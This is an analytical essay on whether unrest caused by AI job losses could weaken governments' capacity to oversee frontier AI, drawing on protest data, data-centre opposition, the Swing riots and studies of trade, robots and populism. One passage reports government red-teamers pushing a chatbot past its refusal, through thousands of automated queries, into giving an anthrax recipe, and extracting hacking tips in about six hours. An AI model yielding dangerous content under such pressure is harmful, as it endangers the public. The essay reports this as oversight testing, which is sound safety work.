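# Social unrest and government capacity to oversee frontier AI

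## The argument and what it assumes

"Frontier AI" commonly refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Several governments now test these models and write rules for them. Their main worry is catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a national or global scale through misuse or loss of human control. The same models may also take over a great deal of paid work and disrupt daily life within a few years, and the people who lose out may respond with unrest. The question is whether this turmoil could leave governments less able to oversee AI.

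Some writers on AI policy think social unrest could leave governments less able to oversee frontier AI, and that this would happen at the worst possible moment. Others expect governments to build serious controls only once unrest forces them to.

### What oversight involves

Overseeing frontier AI requires testing models, reading what companies report, writing rules and enforcing them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one such test, in which four experts in a London government office tried to get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first. The experts then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same office's red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) needed about six hours to get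 hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts what a government might ask developers to report into four groups. Developers would notify the government before a frontier training run (the long computation that produces a new model), describe their physical security and cybersecurity, report large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs, and share the results of safety tests. The proposal would enforce these requirements by stopping any developer that refused oversight from buying the most advanced AI chips, which are scarce. Actual practice falls well short of this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates evaluation, verification and compliance as relatively weak, and finds that incident reporting and emergency response lag too.

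Oversight needs people who understand the models, and AI companies want to hire the same people. The British institute pays staff below senior level at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. Testing is also expensive. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), an evaluation with a small computing budget can make a model look less dangerous than it is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises feedback from several commenters who question whether the state's government has the technical expertise to regulate AI, and from a few who doubt that meaningful oversight is viable at all.

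The best-known public bodies doing this work are in London, Washington and Brussels. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British science ministry, tests leading models before and after release and advises ministers, but it has no regulatory power. CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the US government's testing centre in the Commerce Department, formerly called the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. It works through agreements with companies. NIST, the federal standards institute, announced the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI, and *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports later ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Unlike the other two bodies,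 it is backed by a law that lets the Commission demand information from developers and fine them.

### State capacity and its five parts

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governing frontier AI takes more capacity than enforcing a fixed set of rules, because knowledge about harms and safeguards is incomplete and arrives late, and officials have to keep revising what they do. For AI oversight, capacity has five parts: attention, staff, money, independence and legitimacy.

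Attention is the time and interest of ministers, legislators and senior officials. It depends partly on salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters when they judge politicians. Crowding out happens when one problem takes attention, staff or money that another would have received. The sums in AI oversight are small. CAISI, the US center, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

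Agency independence is an agency's freedom, in law and in practice, to reach and publish findings that the politicians it answers to dislike. Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that a body has the right to decide and that people should obey it. Politicisation threatens both. It covers politicians steering an agency's staff or findings and, linked to that, the public judging the agency by party loyalty. One possible source is populism, which sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and claims that it alone speaks for the people. In anti-technocratic populism, that elite includes experts and the agencies that employ them. An oversight body could keep its staff and budget under a populist government and still lose most of its usefulness if only one party's supporters believed its reports.

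### What counts as unrest

Unrest here means collective disorder or sustained mass protest that a government must respond to, so bad opinion polls alone don't count. Backlash is broader and covers organised public or political hostility to AI, with or without unrest. An economic crisis is separate, because a recession can cut a regulator's budget without causing unrest. Ordinary partisan conflict, such as a bitter fight between two parties over an AI bill, is also separate.

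A few cases are close to the boundary between backlash and unrest. A petition in a small Pennsylvania town against a proposed data centre gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project, according to the essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. This was effective backlash but not unrest, because nobody had to restore order or drop other work to deal with it. If campaigns like it turned into months of blockades, they would become unrest.

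A general strike counts as unrest, even if it is lawful and peaceful, if it lasts long enough that the government has to act. It is harder to decide whether AI caused the strike. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects that once people are paying attention to the prospect of AI job losses, they will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause.

Voters can express a backlash against AI by giving an anti-AI party a landslide victory. This might affect an oversight body more than any riot, because the new government could close the body or triple its budget. But elections are meant to allow such changes, and the winners would probably take office with more legitimacy than their predecessors had.

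These distinctions keep the argument testable. If every form of anger at AI counted as unrest, the claim that AI produces unrest would already be true, and readers would learn little from it about what happens to governments.

### The four premises

Anton Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* is probably the clearest statement of the worry. Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, expects a gap, likely of some years, between AI that can do most human work and AI that far exceeds human ability. During that gap, governments would face their largest decisions about AI, including whether to allow the more capable AI at all. By then, the loss of white-collar jobs may have turned politics towards crackdowns on AI or unsustainable social spending. Legislators would be getting wake-up calls about many issues at once and would struggle to pick out the important ones. Even if one spurred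 them to act, Leicht writes, "an external shock might come too late to empower states" with the capacity to do so. Leicht also worries about war between countries with unequal access to AI and about slow governments, neither of which depends on unrest.

The part of the worry that does depend on unrest has four premises:

1. Rapid AI change produces unrest.
2. Unrest draws down one or more of the five parts of state capacity.
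3. Oversight needs those parts during the period of greatest danger, and governments cannot rebuild them in time.
4. Nothing offsets the loss, such as new powers that governments win in a crisis.

There is also a background assumption, that government oversight lowers catastrophic AI risk in the first place. If it doesn't, losing it costs little.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is invented, but it illustrates how a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step towards it is plausible. A 24 per cent chance of losing oversight at a dangerous time would still be worth a lot of effort to avoid.

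Premise 1 is empirical, but for now it is mostly a forecast. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the usual reason for it. The Industrial Revolution took decades, which gave people and institutions time to adapt, whereas AI could displace workers in many industries at once, faster than they can retrain. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make about AI risk, found five speakers who argued similarly. Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025) makes a much bolder argument, suggesting that displacing educated elites could trigger a breakdown of the American state.

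There are good reasons for doubt. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* points out that nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will cause massive job losses. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots, cautions that the historical link between technological change and political breakdown is not simple. Industrialisation in late Tsarist Russia coincided with repression and war, and Weimar Germany's political order was already vulnerable when mass unemployment hit. Fast, heavy job displacement in several countries with no more protest than usual would refute premise 1, but slow displacement wouldn't test it.

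Premise 2 is also empirical, and older crises offer plenty of evidence on it. The most discussed mechanism is crowding out. Leicht argues in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that job losses displace other issues because voters notice them, vote on them, and hear about them from parties with long practice at pro-jobs messaging. At the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for AI computing, executives promised enormous changes to science and productivity, but journalists repeatedly asked about jobs. On this account, politicians give AI more attention than before, but they focus on employment and give little attention to catastrophic risk.

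It is less obvious that unrest would take staff or money from AI oversight bodies. They are tiny, and a government facing riots mostly needs police officers and benefits clerks, not machine learning researchers. But a small agency with few political allies is easy to cut. If regulators' staffing, budgets and output held steady through past episodes of unrest, premise 2 would be doubtful. A separate argument is that AI can drain capacity without any unrest. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) describes agencies swamped by AI-written submissions that they have no time to read.

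Premise 3 combines an empirical claim about how long rebuilding takes with a guess about when the danger peaks. The British case is fairly encouraging about rebuilding. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023. The New York Times reports that by May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Two and a half years is quick if the dangerous period lasts a decade, but too slow if it lasts one year. Britain also built the institute in fairly calm conditions, and the institute tests models but has no enforcement power. Premise 3 would fail if agencies that had lost staff and funding usually recovered within a year or two and the dangerous period lasted longer than that. It would also fail if oversight could work with very little capacity.

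Premise 4 is about the net effect of unrest, so showing that unrest does some damage can't establish it. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, thinks that public hostility will make the near-absence of federal AI regulation in the United States politically unsustainable, but that the longer legislators wait, the more likely they are to react hastily to a crisis. Leicht, in an interview for ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis*, similarly expects a policy window after the 2026 midterm elections, a short period in which previously blocked reforms can pass.

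Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, go further and treat unrest as a route to safety. On their account, sudden job losses would anger workers in many countries at once. Unions would coordinate across borders, worried business owners would join them, and together they could force an international ban on frontier AI research. They argue that the losses must be sudden because elites can defuse anger over gradual losses with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that rapid unemployment might instead bring an authoritarian backlash, which would make international cooperation less likely. Governments would have to enforce a ban for years, so it would still require state capacity, though perhaps a less specialised kind. Checking whether a data centre is running a forbidden training job is plausibly easier than judging whether a finished model is dangerous.

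Evidence would refute premise 4 if it showed that crises tend to give governments more of the relevant capacity than they take away, and soon enough to use it. Some past crises did build capacity, but these cases are relevant to AI only if such gains reach the bodies that oversee it.

### How researchers could test it

Much of the best evidence on these premises comes from natural experiments, which are outside events that hit some places or people harder than others, letting researchers estimate the events' effects by comparison. For example, suppose two similar regions each carry out 100 food inspections a month. A flood hits one of them, and its inspectors leave to help with relief work. The next month, the flooded region carries out 70 inspections and the dry one 95. Researchers use the dry region's drop of 5 to estimate what would have happened in the flooded region without the flood,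 so they attribute the other 25 of its 30 lost inspections to the flood. This works only if inspections in the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount and the flood didn't affect the dry region. If the dry region had lent out inspectors too, the estimate would be too small. Whether a sound result about floods and food inspections also applies to unrest and AI oversight is a separate judgement.

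*What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 people, gives weaker evidence about causes. It compares workers' political attitudes with how strongly they believe AI will threaten their own jobs over the next ten years. In some groups, workers who believe more strongly that AI will replace their job tend to support redistribution more. But no outside event determined which workers were worried, and people who already favoured redistribution may be quicker to see AI as a threat. The survey also covers only the link from fear about jobs to political opinion, not protest or government action.

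No study has measured the whole chain for AI, from rapid change through unrest and lost capacity to weaker oversight. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue for the last step, that a society loses its ability to coordinate against catastrophic risks when its AI-governing institutions weaken, but they do not measure it. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles calls the question of how to stop job displacement from leading to human disempowerment "highly neglected". The first government AI safety institutes date from late 2023 and have hardly any history of crises to study, so most of the evidence has to come from older agencies and other kinds of trouble.

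## Protest and violence over AI so far

By early December 2026, AI had produced a strong backlash, especially in the United States, but very little unrest. Street protests over AI were still small. Opposition to data centres was much larger, though opponents mostly worked through council meetings, petitions and state legislatures. There had also been a few violent attacks on people connected with AI.

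### Protests against AI companies

PauseAI UK, which wants to halt work on the most advanced AI, held its first protest in 2023 outside Google DeepMind's London office. Two people turned up, according to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). On 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people on a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and called it the largest protest yet specifically about AI. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* gives an organisers' figure of up to 500 for what seems to be the same march. On 21 November, about 1,000 people marched to Downing Street, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Hundreds marched there on 5 December with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, as Mills reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

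Crowds in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, have been smaller. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reports "dozens" of people outside Anthropic in March. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the same crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reports that about two dozen people attended a September rally outside Dreamforce, a large software conference.

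The widest protest so far was a walkout on 20 October. The nonprofit Irreplaceable, whose founders include climate activists and union leaders, organised rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) counted about two dozen people at the San Francisco rally. Even if every other rally had been ten times as big, the national total would have been about 12,000. By comparison, tens of thousands of people joined a single anti-immigration rally in London in May, according to Camino Gonzalez's *UK far-right group stages anti-immigration protest in London* (2026).

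### Opposition to data centres

Campaigns against data centres have achieved far more. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That roughly matches the total for all of 2025. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same quarter. The project figures may overstate the campaigns' effect, because developers also struggle with regulations and an ageing electricity grid. In Wake County, North Carolina, residents protested and petitioned against a 250-megawatt data centre, but the developer cited changes to zoning rules when it withdrew.

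Much of this opposition now goes through legislatures. Data Center Watch found that state legislators filed more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, and New York has since become the first state to impose a moratorium on the largest data centres. *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (Hedrick, 2026) reports that the city's council president planned to propose a pause in July after a city commission had rejected one. The issue has also moved into local elections, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

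Governors, legislators and councillors spend some of their time on all this, but it is backlash rather than unrest, and it is mostly about things other than jobs. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), by the Soufan Center, a research group that studies political violence, tracked posts about data centres on X and Reddit from July 2025 to July 2026 and found that complaints centred on electricity and water. Its search terms were about data centres, which made fears about work less likely to come up. Still, people who object to higher electricity bills would presumably object even if AI replaced no workers, and premise 1 is mainly about what happens when AI does replace workers.

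### Strikes over automation

Strikes can put more pressure on a government than marches of this size. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas in a dispute over pay and automation. The White House pressed employers to raise their offer, and the strike ended after three days. This is probably the closest a recent American dispute over automation has come to unrest, because the government had to act. But the dockworkers were worried about automated cranes and gates, not frontier AI.

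The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike was more directly about AI. It lasted 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI in scriptwriting. The federal government could leave the two sides to settle it because the resulting shortage of new television shows was not an emergency.

### Attacks and threats

In early April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis councilman Ron Gibson's home and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says someone fired shots at his home* (2026) reports that the shots woke Gibson and his 8-year-old son, but neither was hurt. Gibson had recently backed a data centre in his district.

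On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that he was carrying a list of other AI executives' names and home addresses, and that he had written about AI causing human extinction. He had also posted in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about the accused man's mental health emerged at a court hearing in July. Within two days of the firebombing, police arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house. Police released both while investigating, and reportedly found no link to the first suspect.

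Most other incidents have been in local politics. Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* reports an Indiana councilwoman's claim that a hoax call had sent armed police to her family while she was at a data centre meeting. It also describes an arrest in Troy, Illinois, over a threat to shoot officials or contractors. In the Netherlands, Extinction Rebellion activists threw balloons full of chemicals at a Microsoft data centre. In June, US authorities disrupted a plot to kill senior officials at a White House event, and the Soufan Center lists data centres' water use among the plotters' many grievances.

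These are serious crimes, but ordinary policing could handle them. They also come as political violence in the United States is rising for many reasons. Princeton SPIA (2026) found that threats against officials spiked in 2025, so some people now making threats over data centres might otherwise have made them over something else. In its year of monitoring, the Soufan Center found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of all the hostile posts. Most direct threats of violence were against infrastructure rather than people.

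Still, violence on this scale can reduce state capacity a little without any mass movement. The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a contested data centre was under construction, resigned in May, citing death threats. A West Point study found that grievances were shifting from executives to local officials, according to the Miami Herald. The political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, whom Wilkins quotes in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis*, expects that as executives hire more guards, the risk may move to easier targets such as local policymakers and researchers on open campuses. A few resignations could seriously weaken an AI testing body with about 100 staff. So far, most of the known threats have been to executives and local officials.

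### Hostile opinion and AI populism

Far more people dislike or fear AI than do anything about it. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If that holds for all US adults, it is more than 190 million people.

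Answering a poll takes little effort, whereas joining a protest can mean losing a day's pay and sometimes getting a criminal record. Signing up to a campaign is somewhere in between. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies, but only about 1,000 people marched in November. Governments also have to respond to disruption such as a closed port, while they can ignore a bad poll until the next election.

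In jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun attributes much of this hostility to AI populism, which she defines as a worldview that treats AI as a political project of the elite that people should resist. AI populists think that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on the public to lay off workers and monitor everyone else. They don't much care whether a chatbot is useful or whether driverless cars are safer, because they object to who is changing society and for whose benefit. On this account, blocking a data centre appeals to people who have no other influence over AI, even if the company builds it somewhere else.

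Sun thinks established interest groups will attach AI to policies they already wanted, and calls the attacks on Altman and Gibson "warning shots". The concept explains why people with very different complaints end up on the same side, but it fits the attacks less well. Sun admits not knowing the attackers' motives, and the man accused of the firebombing had written about extinction, which is a different fear from losing work to machines owned by billionaires.

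AI populism mainly targets companies rather than expert agencies, so it is also not yet anti-technocratic. That could change if the public came to see AI testing bodies as the companies' partners. CAISI might be vulnerable to this because it depends on voluntary agreements with the companies.

### The missing white-collar jobs

If job losses are supposed to drive the unrest, it matters how many jobs AI has already taken. People often cite a figure from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. Axios reported in November 2026 that they found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

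AI is only one possible cause. The 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment and researchers' projection of the pre-pandemic trend, which might not have continued even without AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. The decline also began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms could have replaced many workers with it. AI could account for a large share of the gap by now, but its effect can't be separated from the other causes using these numbers.

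Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect would equal about 1 per cent of American jobs. The researchers also attribute the gap to firms hiring fewer people, rather than to layoffs. That probably makes protest less likely, because graduates who get no reply to their applications don't know each other or whom to blame, unlike workers at a closing factory.

### The Luddites and the Swing riots

Britain has seen much larger unrest over machines. From 1811 to 1816, textile workers known as Luddites broke machinery in Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire. The government sent about 12,000 troops. The historian Eric Hobsbawm pointed out that this was more than Wellington took to Portugal in 1808 to fight the French. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

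The Swing riots of 1830–32 were larger still. Farm labourers across southern and eastern England smashed threshing machines, burned haystacks and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Threshing by hand had been their main winter work. The courts tried nearly 2,000 people, according to Hobsbawm and George Rudé's *Captain Swing* (1969). The state hanged 19 of them and transported about 500 to Australia. Fear of further disorder helped reformers widen the vote in 1832.

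Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), tested whether the threshing machines caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to find out which parishes had machines before 1830, and compared these with records of about 3,000 incidents. About 26 per cent of parishes with an advertised machine had a riot, against about 14 per cent of the others.

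That comparison alone can't show that the machines caused the riots, because farmers might have bought them in places that were already tense. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil type. Heavy soils suited wheat, and threshing machines worked best on wheat, so heavy soil made a parish more likely to have machines regardless of its politics. Parishes with heavy soil also had more riots. The method works only if soil affected rioting solely through the machines. That is open to some doubt, since wheat-growing areas may have had poorer labourers or less winter work even without the machines.

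Two of their other results are relevant to AI. Machines led to less rioting where workers could find other jobs nearby, and to more where the enclosure of common land had already made them poorer. Roughly three in four parishes with a machine had no riots. Displacement seems to make unrest more likely but not inevitable, and a lot depends on what else displaced workers can do.

The comparison has limits. An office worker who loses work to an AI model can't walk up to it and break it, as a labourer in 1830 could with a machine, but can vote and may receive unemployment benefits. The riots also provide little evidence about premise 2, because the British state of 1830 had few specialist regulators for unrest to distract.

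### How far the first premise holds

Premise 1, that rapid AI change produces unrest, has some support from history but little so far from AI itself. The lack of unrest isn't much evidence against the premise, because AI has not yet clearly caused fast, heavy job losses. Unrest could also begin before such losses. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause a sudden break in social life, and criticises scenarios in which society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The argument is theoretical, but the rush of sign-ups to PauseAI UK in September is a small example of how quickly expectations can prompt people to act.

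Unrest would have to be much larger than anything AI has caused so far to reduce governments' capacity to oversee frontier AI. England and Wales had about 14 million people in 1831, so 3,000 incidents there would correspond to more than 70,000 in the United States today. Governments would probably start to drop other work well before that point, perhaps if crowds of 100,000 or more kept returning for weeks, or if strikes closed ports or power stations. The largest AI march so far would have to grow about a hundredfold to reach 100,000 people.

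Unrest over AI could spread quickly. Labourers in Kent broke the first threshing machine of the Swing riots in late August 1830, and by November the riots had spread across much of southern England.

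## From lost jobs to votes against experts

Most people who lose work to AI will probably never riot, but nearly all of them can vote. If enough of them help to elect a populist government, AI oversight bodies could lose independence and legitimacy without any unrest. For that to happen, economic losses would have to push voters towards populists, and populist gains would have to make politics more hostile to experts. Researchers have tested the first link many times, using trade, robots and financial crises, and they usually find it, but they have much less evidence on the second.

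Most of the European studies measure votes for radical-right parties. These parties are usually populist, but people can vote for them without strong opinions about experts.

### Measuring who lost out

Trade with China is the best-studied case. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010. The surge is a useful natural experiment because the imports hurt some places far more than others.

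Researchers calculate a region's exposure from the industries it had before the surge. Suppose Chinese textile imports grow by €1,000 for every textile worker in the country. A region where 20 per cent of workers make textiles then has an exposure of €200 per worker, and a region where 2 per cent do has an exposure of €20. Researchers add up each region's figures across all industries and check whether votes changed more in regions with higher totals.

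But a country might import more because its own factories were already failing, or because its shoppers had more to spend. Researchers therefore predict each region's exposure using China's exports to other rich countries. A failing mill in Lancashire has almost no effect on how many Chinese shirts Americans buy, whereas cheaper production in China raises sales in both Britain and America. Economists call this kind of predictor an instrumental variable, and Caprettini and Voth used soil type as one to study the Swing riots.

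### Chinese imports and American elections

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to US elections from 2000 to 2016. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to Congress rose by about 12 percentage points more in districts at the 75th percentile of exposure than in districts at the 25th. Conservative Republicans made the gains, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats.

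Republicans won these seats without winning a larger share of the overall vote. They did better in close races, while Democrats gained votes in seats that weren't competitive. In presidential elections, a similar difference in exposure raised the Republican share by about 1 point between 2000 and 2016. This effect is small, but Autor and colleagues calculate that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and therefore the presidency. The calculation assumes that imports affected the election only by changing local vote shares.

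Exposure helped conservative Republicans in counties with a white majority, but in counties where non-Hispanic white people were a minority, it raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by about 21 percentage points.

Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". The estimate for conservative Republicans falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and splitting the counties by race makes a false positive more likely. The effect on seats in Congress appeared only in 2010, nine years after China joined the World Trade Organization. If AI followed the same timetable, the political damage might come after the most dangerous years had passed.

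### Brexit and the European radical right

*The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2017) studied 76 elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. Increasing a region's exposure to import competition from the 25th percentile to the 75th raised the radical-right vote by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect is noticeable but not dramatic, since the average radical-right vote was 5 per cent.

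Service workers and public employees reacted about as strongly as everyone else, even though Chinese imports did not directly threaten their jobs. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting, which means people respond to how their region or country is doing as well as to their own finances. If people respond to AI the same way, the political reaction could spread well beyond those who lose their jobs.

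The same researchers found a similar pattern in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In *Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2016), a one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure to Chinese imports was associated with about 2 percentage points more support for Leave. *Not so far east* independently confirmed the result and found an apparently larger effect for imports from central and eastern Europe.

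Leave won with 51.9 per cent, so a national shift of 2 points could have decided the result. But these studies can't measure national shifts, because they compare regions within a country. If imports had raised the Leave vote by 5 points everywhere and by another 2 points in the worst-hit places, the method would detect only the extra 2 points. This would be a bigger problem for studying AI, which could reach every region at about the same time.

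### Industrial robots

Robots are a closer comparison with AI than imports are. In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) used much the same method for 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016, with robots in place of imports. A one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure to robots raised the radical right's vote share, which averaged 5.7 per cent, by 1.8 percentage points.

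They also estimated how exposed individual voters were. A person's current job is a poor guide, because automation may already have moved them from a car factory to a café. Anelli and colleagues instead used age, sex, education and region to predict what job each person would probably have had before the robots arrived. They combined this with how easily machines could do that job and how quickly the country was installing robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure raised the chance of voting for the radical right by between 1.3 and 2.8 percentage points, depending on how they scored the jobs. The result holds in the published version, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, after controlling for hostility to immigrants, worries about status, traditional values and globalisation.

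The radical right benefits most, which is a little odd because workers at risk from automation tend to want more redistribution, and left-wing parties usually offer it. Anelli and colleagues suggest that many voters no longer believe governments can afford to compensate them, and that factory workers are less attached to the left because trade unions are weaker. Nationalist parties also promise protection in general terms, which can appeal to people however they lost their jobs. *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022) reports that the published research also found a smaller increase in support for the radical left.

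### Financial crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) covers more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30 per cent on average, for example from 10 to 13 per cent. Governments' majorities shrank, parliaments split into more parties, and street protests became more common.

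Ordinary recessions didn't have the same effect. One explanation Funke, Schularick and Trebesch offer is that voters blame a financial crisis on bankers and politicians but see a normal recession as closer to bad luck. If that is right, job losses from AI might have effects more like those of a financial crisis, because voters could easily blame them on decisions by a few rich executives.

Much of the effect faded within a decade. Autor and colleagues cite similar research on the US Congress, where voting became more polarised after financial crises, but only temporarily. A temporary effect could still do serious harm if it came during the most important decisions about AI. The long historical comparison is weaker evidence about causes than the trade studies, because something else may have caused both the crisis and the political change.

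### Distrust of politicians and distrust of experts

Economic shocks seem to reduce trust in political institutions. *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev, Papaioannou and Passari, 2017) compared European regions before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Where unemployment rose more, populist parties gained more votes, and trust in national parliaments and European institutions fell further. To test whether unemployment was the cause, the paper used the size of each region's construction industry before the crisis, since building collapsed when the boom ended. People's trust in each other hardly changed, so the crisis doesn't seem to have made them more suspicious in general.

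Robots had a similar effect. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with how democracy worked, and less likely to think they could influence politics.

But these studies don't measure trust in scientists, regulators or other experts. Someone can despise their member of parliament and still believe a food safety inspector. Distrust could plausibly spread from politicians to agencies, especially if people think politicians and officials belong to the same elite. But people who lose faith in politicians may instead want independent experts to have more power.

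Votes for the radical right don't fill this gap. Colantone and Stanig score a party's nationalism by counting the statements in its manifesto about the national way of life, traditional morality, law and order, and multiculturalism, so a party could get the highest score without mentioning experts.

Populists also differ a lot in how they talk about expertise. During the Brexit campaign, the Leave politician Michael Gove said that people in Britain had had enough of experts from organisations that kept getting things wrong. Andrej Babiš, a billionaire whose populist party won the Czech election in 2017, promised competent management and said he would run the state like a business. A shock that helped someone like Babiš might put pressure on independent agencies for other reasons, but support for him wouldn't be evidence that voters had turned against expertise.

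Populist governments may weaken expert agencies even if their voters are not hostile to experts. People might elect a party because of immigration or living costs, and its leaders might then weaken agencies that most of those voters had never thought about. The risk to AI oversight would then depend mainly on what populists do to agencies once in office. The evidence linking shocks to votes would still be relevant, even if shocks had no effect on trust in experts.

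### How much is economic?

Yotam Margalit, in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019), argues that researchers have exaggerated the role of economic shocks in populism, and that concerns about immigration and cultural change matter more. Margalit points out that a cause can decide an election without explaining most of the votes. If imports moved 2 per cent of voters to Leave, they could have decided the Brexit referendum, but nearly 50 per cent would have voted Leave anyway.

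Recent election results also suggest that shocks of this size can't be the whole explanation. According to *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe*, Alternative for Germany won 10.4 per cent of the vote in 2021 and 20.8 per cent in 2025. Austria's Freedom Party rose from about 16 per cent in 2019 to about 29 per cent in 2024. The 0.7 points from imports and 1.8 points from robots are small compared with these rises, even allowing for national effects that the studies miss.

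The Brexit research is harder to interpret. Voters who worried about immigration were much more likely to support Leave, and once Colantone and Stanig accounted for those worries, imports predicted very little of the support for Leave. This could mean that immigration was the real cause, but regions with more immigrants overall weren't more likely to vote Leave. The later version, Colantone and Stanig (2018), *Global Competition and Brexit*, did find a link between the Leave vote and immigration from countries that had recently joined the EU.

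The other possibility is that economic decline made people more hostile to immigration, which led them to vote Leave. Import exposure did predict attitudes to immigration better than the number of immigrants did. If this is what happened, controlling for those attitudes hides the effect of imports, because it compares only people who are equally hostile to immigration.

The best reply to Margalit is *The Populist Backlash Against Globalization* (Scheiring and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 36 studies designed to find causes. All 36 reported that economic insecurity increased populism, and a common estimate was that it explained about one-third of recent rises in populist support. Scheiring and colleagues also found signs that studies showing no effect were less likely to be published, but the link remained after they corrected for this publication bias.

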